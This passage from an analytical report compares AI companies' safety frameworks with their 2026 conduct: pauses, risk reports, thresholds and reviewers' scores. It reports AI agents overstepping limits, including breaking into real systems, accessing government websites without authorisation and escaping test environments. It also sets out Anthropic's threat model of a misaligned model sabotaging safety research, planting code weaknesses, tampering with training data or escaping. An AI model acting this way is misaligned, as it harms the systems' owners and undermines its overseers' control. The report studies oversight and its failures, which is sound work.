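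Much of this effort addressed misalignment, which OpenAI's 2025 framework mostly treated as a risk still under study. The new monitoring also covers training and testing, which the framework's misalignment rule did not cover. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change the framework to include these safeguards.

### Astra and the rule to halt

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Version 2 of its framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

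OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown that the framework required. The pause may have complied with the rule, since OpenAI itself writes the standard for Critical safeguards and could say it had already specified enough of them. But it was narrower than the complete stop that "halt" suggests.

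On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest run. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, it confirmed Astra's Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. The most drastic rule in any of the big three frameworks had led to a partial stoppage of less than a month. Even that was unusual, and *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) describes it as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

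OpenAI designed the safeguards for two dangers: attackers using Astra, and Astra taking unauthorised actions without any malicious user. Its tests covered both:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses hacking requests that use tricks to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

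The first result means Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, compared with two in five for its predecessor. An attacker who made many attempts would still get some answers, so OpenAI added classifiers and account monitoring. The second result comes from "honeypots", tests in which engineers plant a tempting target and see whether the model goes after it. A score of zero is encouraging, but it would mean less if Astra could tell a honeypot from a real system.

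OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking skills first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers would get a more restricted model. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones with no obvious connection to security. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring of high-risk users to catch abuse spread over several conversations. This is in tension with zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no record of a business customer's requests after answering them. A bank may want this arrangement to protect its clients' information, but it would also help a hacker who splits an attack into twenty harmless-looking questions.

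### A second pause

Problems continued despite the new controls. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

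On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay partly for persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't much use, but a persistent agent may also try to get around restrictions meant to stop it. The delay came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

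On the same day, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this was not a finished rule.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Models now train without access to the live internet, and a run stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached it. For research jobs, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff still have the 30 minutes set in the August system to decide whether an alarm is real.

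### Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. It assessed misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, treating known and new weapons separately. Anthropic put misalignment first, as it had in its February *Risk Report* (2026), where it called the threat sabotage.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered under misalignment. Six of them start inside the company:

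- doing deliberately poor work across safety research;
- undermining particular safety projects;
- leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use;
- tampering with the training data of later models;
- escaping and operating independently;
- running inside the company without its knowledge.

In the other two, a model undermines research at another AI developer or distorts decisions in a major government.

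Anthropic then divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each part, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

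An incident can raise the estimated risk of a model even if the model is no worse than before. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a narrow, unknown fault that would cause 50 units of harm, and that safeguards fail to prevent 10% of that harm. The estimated risk is 0.5 units (0.1 × 50 × 0.1). If an incident shows that safeguards fail to prevent 40% of the harm, the estimate rises to 2 units (0.1 × 50 × 0.4).

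Anthropic's own claims about these quantities imply that the total risk is very low, but it settled on "low" because it had become less certain of the argument. It later said in the system card for its next models that the rating reflected recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected an error in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low". Seven weeks later, it raised the rating to "low".

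Mowshowitz welcomed the report's candour but doubted the argument. Anthropic relies partly on the idea that its monitoring would detect a model misbehaving badly. Yet it discovered the three break-ins only after events at OpenAI led it to review 141,006 past test runs. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other cases. The objection is serious because missed incidents would affect the share of harm that safeguards prevent, which enters all three parts of the calculation.

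The report has no separate threat model for cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz found odd. Anthropic counted the break-ins as evidence about misalignment. That fits what happened, since no criminal directed the models, but it leaves out the risk that a customer deliberately uses the models' skills for break-ins.

#### Filters that weren't running

The report also disclosed a long failure in Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these protections in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the failure lasted until April 2026. The unfiltered chats averaged about 400,000 a day over those eleven months.

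Anthropic's voluntary policy treats biological weapons more firmly than almost any other risk, with a threshold, named safeguards and a required response. Yet the policy didn't reveal that the filters weren't running for one group of users, contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one reader's commentary on ai.rud.is, lists known weapons and misalignment as the two areas where Anthropic's assessment worsened, though neither rose above "low". Contractors are less likely than anonymous customers to want a weapon, which limits the damage, but the case shows that a company can have a strict rule and apply it poorly for most of a year.

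#### A model kept for internal use

Anthropic also revealed an unreleased system called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

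Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but, according to commentary on ai.rud.is, seemed less sure of this, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests. In May, METR (2026), an outside group, had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version. That month, METR also assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

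By keeping Model 2 off the market, Anthropic loses sales and denies criminals a stronger tool. This does not reduce the dangers of internal use, and the company can still use the model in its own research. That use may be worth more to Anthropic than the sales, because its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI.

### A pause that Anthropic announced late

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own work.

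*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by 1 September, but some still awaited manual review or better monitoring. This pause probably overlapped with the weeks in which Anthropic was saying it didn't need to pause, although it may have meant a broader pause.

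Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Teams had to meet security targets before returning to their old jobs. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the start of these moves to April, three months before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. So the incidents can't have caused the whole shift.

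### Selling hacking skills to vetted customers

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company restricts who can buy the models that are best at hacking. In June 2026 it released Mythos 5 for trusted customers and Fable 5 for general customers. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* described Mythos 5 as the unrestricted version, available only to selected companies. Anthropic split the later 5.1 models the same way and said they had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any it had released.

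A reader of the voluntary policy would not have predicted this. OpenAI, whose framework has detailed cyber thresholds, reached much the same arrangement with Astra.

Companies can also sell vetted access. Defenders want a model that can find flaws in their software before criminals do, and they may pay a high price for it while it is scarce. Anthropic was planning to widen access when a US government order on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using either model, and the company disabled both for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

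Anthropic objected to the order on grounds of marginal risk. It had examined a jailbreak at the centre of the dispute and argued that Fable 5 gave hackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It also said that if recalling a commercial product over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop. The second point is reasonable, since every model has some weakness. But the marginal-risk argument lets risk rise gradually when several companies use it in turn, and Anthropic was using it to defend a product it was already selling.

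### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks. News reports disagreed about what it was delaying. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release. Besides the training delay, Amodei's essay mentions that Anthropic had recently held back some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had limited staff use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

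Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and better protect its model weights. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

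Six weeks is a significant amount of time in this field, because Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress on these tasks as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

METR's estimate also matters for Anthropic's own threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. METR thought that much of the acceleration came from AI's help. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR measured performance on tasks, while Anthropic's definition uses a different measure and has further conditions. But METR, an outside group, had reported something close to what the threshold describes, and a few weeks later Anthropic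 delayed its next model.

Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

### Incidents, products and staff

The table below compares each company's voluntary framework with what the company did. In most cases the company did more than its framework called for, but in the Astra case it arguably did less.

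| Event | What the framework required | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems | Misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with High hacking ability | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; extended monitoring to training and tests |
| OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Paused work that fell short of new security rules; continued the rest |
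| Anthropic's models break into real systems | Discussion of misalignment in the next Risk Report | Raised the risk rating; paused some training and tests |
| Anthropic's models become very good at hacking | Nothing specific | Sold the least restricted versions only to selected customers |
| Anthropic prepares its next model in November | Nothing specific | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

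Incidents explain the timing of the first pauses and the change in Anthropic's misalignment rating. They don't explain the staff moves that Anthropic began in April or Astra's Critical rating, which came from tests of a model that was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI cited both the rating and the breach as reasons for slowing down in August.

An incident didn't always lead to an announced pause. Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped internal test environments, but in an early September comparison, Nolan named only OpenAI and Anthropic as leading developers that had revealed pauses in training. Google and Meta may have had milder incidents, or they may have changed their work without announcing it.

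Pressure from staff is another likely cause of the pauses. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. A company may listen to its researchers because it agrees with them or because it needs to keep them.

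The companies' products explain less of what they did. OpenAI depends heavily on consumers and Anthropic on businesses, and their voluntary frameworks treat cyberattacks in opposite ways. Yet similar models caused both companies similar problems, and over four months both responded by pausing reinforcement learning, building monitors for misaligned behaviour and limiting access to their best hacking tools.

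### Whether the costs count against the commercial explanation

A company that gives up research time and sales may be putting safety before profit, or it may be protecting its business. A breach frightens customers, can lead to lawsuits, and in Anthropic's case brought questions from a member of the US Congress. Even a company interested only in money would pay for better containment after its models had broken into someone else's computers, so OpenAI's spending on monitoring fits either explanation.

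Both companies were also preparing to go public. Nolan observed in September that they seemed to be competing to look more alert to danger, while trying not to slow down enough to lose customers. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. A general slowdown would help the leader keep its lead, so Anthropic has less to lose by calling for one than a company trying to catch up would.

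Anthropic's strategy makes its safety and commercial motives especially hard to separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company wanted to show that careful development could succeed commercially and to get AI companies to compete on safety. If that works, caution will be profitable, and observers won't be able to tell from a profitable precaution which motive came first.

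Investors didn't punish the November delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% at the opening and closed 15.9% higher. The delay may not have caused the rise, because Nolan also reported rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts doubted them. Even if the delay did please investors, Anthropic couldn't have been sure beforehand that it would.

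Some of Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain as advertising. It paused risky training for weeks before telling the public, while a rival was getting credit for doing the same. Two months before filing to sell shares, it published the failure of its biological filters and other embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz's list of these includes a production run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had revealed much that it didn't have to, although a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose its problems and Anthropic's policy required a report of some kind.

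The pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, called them a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A company can choose a convenient moment for a voluntary pause, but a rule it wrote in advance may take effect just before an important launch.

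Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks of the delay, particularly if a competitor had released a better model by then and Anthropic was losing customers.

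## What outside reviewers score low and say is missing

Reviewers who grade frontier safety frameworks mostly agree on which companies do better, but they give even the highest-ranked companies low marks. They work largely from what companies publish, so their scores are better evidence of written commitments than of decisions such as the pauses of 2026.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Stelling and colleagues drew 65 criteria from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle risk. They grouped these into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, committing to safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Scores on each criterion ran from 0% if the framework didn't mention it to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may" earned less than "we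 will". One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two colleagues checked all 780 scores for consistency.

The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could write much stronger frameworks using only clauses that already exist. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Banks have long had risk officers, board committees and audits, and AI companies could copy them now. On thresholds, a company that copied all the best clauses would still score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to set thresholds well.

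Anthropic came first only because of governance. It has an executive responsible for its policy, a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a trust outside the board that receives its safety reports. On the other three parts, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. Someone who cares more about thresholds than about governance would therefore rank OpenAI first.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Without its governance score, G42 would fall behind Meta and Google DeepMind. The scores are also out of date for four of the five leading developers, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have replaced the versions that SaferAI read. The method also gives a company marks for having a clause, regardless of its quality, so a clear threshold would earn marks even if the company had set it too high to catch a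 dangerous model.

### METR's count and the Future of Life Institute's grades

METR counted elements instead of scoring them. In December 2025 it looked for nine elements in the same twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updates | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
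| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

Counting promises gives firm and weak ones the same credit, and careful readers can disagree about which deserve any. METR lists Google DeepMind, but not xAI, among the companies with conditions for halting development. On halting, Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 25% or less and xAI 50%, a joint top score, even though xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

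The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, grades companies as a whole. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how to weigh the evidence. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from experts agreeing or from averaging an A and an F.

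eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's index. Small changes in score can alter a letter grade. OpenAI's average fell from 2.31 in the previous index to 2.28, and its grade in the new table fell from C+ to C, though the accompanying text still gives it a C+.

Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- between the two indices, even though it had given up its promise to pause in the meantime. One panel member thought that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel had gained a new member, which could explain part of the rise. But Anthropic had also added Risk Reports and outside reviews, and the panel praised its framework as the most detailed. In the grading, these additions evidently outweighed the loss of its strongest promise.

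### Where the rankings agree

The next table compares the three reviews. It leaves out the four companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that have no framework. Two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, still got a D- for frameworks, partly because they have safety teams.

| Company | Identifying risks | Thresholds | Safeguards | Governance | SaferAI overall | METR's elements, of nine | Future of Life Institute, frameworks |
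|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 9 | B- |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 9 | C+ |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 9 | – |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 9 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 9 | C |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 9 | – |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% | 8 | – |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 6 | D |
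| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 5 | – |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 7 | – |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% | 5 | – |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 4 | – |

All three put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top. The six companies with all nine of METR's elements are also SaferAI's six highest scorers, although Microsoft ties with Amazon for sixth place. SaferAI's scores for these six range from 18% to 34%, so METR's count shows which frameworks are complete but can't rank them.

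SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute ranked the five companies they both graded in nearly the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind trading places. If the two rankings were unrelated, a match this close would occur about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). But the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, so its ranking does not independently confirm SaferAI's. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but it also counted work outside the frameworks, such as safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models.

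### Fuller documents or safer practice?

A high score mostly reflects a more complete document. The version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored has the highest score of the twelve for safeguards. Yet Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running for its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, and that version was in force for most of that time. Stelling and colleagues themselves mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on test results that its framework had led people to expect.

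Anthropic restricts sales of the models that are best at hacking, but its voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and so could earn no credit for this practice. For 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best clause comes from the framework of a company outside the five leading developers. Those companies may have better ideas, or, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, an ambitious promise may be easier to make when a company's models are unlikely to trigger it.

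The Future of Life Institute gets somewhat closer to assessing what companies do because it looks at lawsuits, press reports and companies' treatment of staff. For example, its panel thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. Still, the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It also can't grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

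### A common threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to supply something the scoring reviews found missing. They propose minimum thresholds that all companies could share and outsiders could check. Cyberattacks are their fullest example. Because OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities and Google DeepMind's describes harm, readers can't compare the texts directly. Anterola and colleagues translate them into expected harm, the average damage per year:

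1. They divide attacks into ten kinds, from mass phishing by amateurs to operations by states.
2. For each kind, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and by the damage from one success.
3. They repeat the calculation for attackers who have the AI model, and subtract the first result from the second.
4. They add up the differences and multiply the total by a figure for access. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, access for vetted customers as less, and open weights possibly as more.

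Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The yearly damage is $200 million. If an AI model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the damage becomes $360 million, so the model adds $160 million. If vetting customers cut exposure to a tenth of its level under public release, the model would add $16 million.

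For their actual estimate, Anterola and colleagues started from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add roughly $68 billion. They compared this with $1 billion, the property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. To stay below that threshold, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 68).

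These figures are very rough. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the access figures are the researchers' own guesses. SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, while the $68 billion is a total for the year. About 73% of that total comes from phishing and other common crimes, which defenders also use AI to fight. Even if defenders prevented all of that damage, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion that unrestricted public access exceeds the reference point is fairly robust. Whether vetting customers is enough depends on measurements that nobody has published.

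Under this threshold, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network from start to finish, using no more than 100 million tokens. None of the models in the comparison had done this before April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, but the harm calculation shows why this new ability matters and how tightly a company should then restrict access.

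The proposed rule is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, but a single success always passes it. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and with the type of interval it uses, one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%. A minimum of 1% would work better, since one success in ten would fail and two, with a lower end of about 2.5%, would pass.

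OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High under its framework and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's voluntary policy did not require a response. A shared threshold would have covered both models.

#### Why the method stops short for biology

Anterola and colleagues found no threshold for biological weapons that they could defend. They split an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiplied the chances of success at each. If every stage had a 50% chance, the whole attack would succeed 1.6% of the time. A chatbot that made the planning stage certain to succeed would only double this, to 3.1%, because the attacker would still have to obtain, produce and spread the agent.

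That is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker may have several ways to get through a stage and automated laboratories are making the physical work easier. The method's main obstacle is a lack of data. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so researchers can't check their estimates against real cases as they can for cybercrime. No single test covers the whole process, leaves room for models to improve, and has been confirmed by other groups.

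#### Why automated research needs a different measure

Automated AI research has no particular route to harm that researchers could model, and no earlier case to learn from. Anterola and colleagues would therefore measure the rate of AI progress itself, using benchmark scores, which outsiders can see. A model would cross their threshold if it made progress at least five times as fast as the existing trend for at least three months.

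Anterola and colleagues took the figure from OpenAI's Critical threshold, reading "several months" as three. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, also requires 12 extra months of progress, but OpenAI's requires them in less time, so a model would normally reach Anthropic's first. By choosing the later threshold, they get a minimum that all three companies have in effect already accepted, since Google DeepMind's "substantially" is loose enough to include it.

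The rule gains agreement by being very lenient. Even a lasting doubling of the speed of progress, which would be a dramatic change, would never trigger it. By the time anyone could confirm a fivefold rate, AI would have made more than a year's progress in three months, leaving little time to prepare safeguards.

### Weak measures against misalignment

Protection against loss of control got the lowest marks of the safeguards Stelling and colleagues scored. The median was 6%, and the highest score was OpenAI's 30%. The reviewers credited OpenAI's list of claims that could show a model is safe, but objected that the claims describe how a safe model behaves without setting a measurable standard for safeguards to meet.

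In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch likewise found that the framework's safeguards were inadequate and that it set no standard of proof. The rule also applies only to models with High hacking ability, which makes the problem worse.

The best defence is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable model has the aims its developers intended. A company that promised a specific technique might have to keep using it after researchers showed that it fails. That is a good reason not to specify the technique, but it doesn't justify leaving open whether any safeguard is necessary. SaferAI's scores also predate Google DeepMind's duty to assess misalignment, Meta's tests for loss of control and Anthropic's threshold for sabotage, so the gap has probably narrowed among the leading developers.

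### Testing after staff already use the model

The Future of Life Institute's panel thinks companies assess the risks of internal use too little and too late. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute wants it to assess those risks before many employees start using a model. No other company disclosed when it ran outside tests relative to internal use, so OpenAI may have drawn criticism partly for being more open.

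A company could answer that its employees are identifiable, have passed background checks and are far fewer than its customers. Outside testers also learn more from a nearly finished model than from one that will change the following week. These arguments are fairly strong for misuse but weak for misalignment, where the worry is what the model does with access to the company's code and computers, however trustworthy the staff are. OpenAI's later adoption of separate safeguards for research and internal use suggests it came to share some of the panel's concern. METR's May 2026 review of AI agents inside four companies also shows outsiders can examine internal use without waiting for a release.

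### No stated level of acceptable risk

None of the twelve companies states the highest probability it would accept for a disaster of a given size. Stelling and colleagues want a limit such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Meta scored highest on this criterion, at 22%, mainly because it described the catastrophes it wants to prevent.

OpenAI defines severe harm but not an acceptable probability of it. Its framework is compatible with tolerating a 1% yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster, which amounts to $2 billion in expected damage a year, or a 0.01% chance, which amounts to $20 million.

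Companies can reply that any such number would be a guess, and Anterola and colleagues partly support them. Even for cyberattacks, where the data are best, their baseline has a tenfold range of uncertainty, and for biology they couldn't produce a figure. A precise limit might also encourage staff to adjust their estimates until a model passes. But a company that releases a powerful model has already accepted some level of risk, and publishing a rough limit would at least let outsiders notice if the company later raised it.

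### Security that falls short of the threat

Companies describe dangers that would attract foreign intelligence services, but often promise less security than it would take to stop those services. For example, Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend SL4 security for automated AI research but don't promise to reach it alone. OpenAI doesn't name the attackers its security should stop. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for its security targets, the lowest score, compared with 90% for G42 and 75% for Google DeepMind.

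OpenAI could name the kind of attacker it means to stop, as other companies do. The usual defence is cost and feasibility, as in Karnofsky's argument about SL5, and a company also has good reason not to publish details that would help a thief. Neither reason prevents OpenAI from naming the kind of attacker.

Scores for security measures also depend on how much a company writes about them. Amazon scored 74%, the highest of the twelve. It describes its measures in almost three pages, naming its encryption standards and a key-management service from its own cloud business. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. Amazon may well have better security, but it also sells secure computing, so it already had much of the description ready.

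### Risks left off the list

One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of any discussion of how companies choose risks. Stelling and colleagues likewise found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 gave more than a minimal explanation of what they had left out.

Manipulation is the most obvious omission, though xAI and Microsoft have added it since METR's December 2025 comparison. No company in METR's table lists concentration of power, in which AI helps a small group gain control over a country or an economy. None lists harms from interactions among many AI systems either. Trading agents from five companies could each behave sensibly and still crash a market together, even if no model reached a dangerous level of ability. Testing models one at a time would miss this risk.

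Companies also do little to look for dangers they haven't thought of. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for this in SaferAI's review, and the others scored no more than 10%. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

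#### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum argues that frameworks should focus on severe dangers with particular features, such as heightened marginal risk. In its view, other harms still matter, but other policies can deal with them.

Thresholds and halts suit dangers that people can test for and that could do great damage before anyone had time to respond much better than they suit slow, widespread harms. It is hard to say at what test score a model starts to concentrate power, and a company that halted development over a danger it couldn't measure wouldn't know when to resume. Every additional risk also takes up the time of scarce experts. Cohere gives a related reason for leaving out autonomy and self-copying. It says research on their likelihood is still immature and often doesn't clearly explain how the harm would happen.

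xAI's bare mention of manipulation illustrates the danger of a longer list. But the Forum's argument mainly concerns which risks should have thresholds. A company could keep its list short, explain each omission and still have a team looking for new dangers. Cohere's reason also has an awkward consequence, since a risk would stay off the list until researchers understood it well, and by then models might already pose it.

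### "Sufficiently minimize" and other vague words

OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and other companies use words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a bypass success rate below 1%. Meta has since published example figures for biology, but they are lenient.

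Some frameworks have become vaguer. In version 2 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantially faster AI progress and named three internal councils that reviewed its decisions. Version 3.0 dropped the figure and replaced the councils' names with "appropriate governance function". xAI's February 2025 draft promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but the August version said only that the company "may" do so.

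Coggins and colleagues (2025) put the objection most strongly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They examined which actions the framework demands, encourages or allows, and concluded that it guarantees no particular safeguard. They are right about the safeguards the framework lists, which are only examples. But its rule to halt at the Critical level had some effect, as the partial pause in work on Astra showed.

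There is also a serious case for flexible wording, because precise wording can turn out to be wrong. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic said its threshold for new biological weapons, read literally, covered "many models already", and that this wasn't the danger it had in mind. It rewrote the threshold the next month. If a company could never change its wording, it might have to impose heavy safeguards on models that don't need them. But outsiders can't easily hold a company to its rules if it rewrites them after its models have met the literal terms.

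Stelling and colleagues suggest that vague wording is reasonable in a framework meant to help a company learn, but not in one that regulators and the public use to check whether the company kept its word. They also allow that outside audits could make up for looser promises if the auditors could see what the company did.

### Few people who can say no

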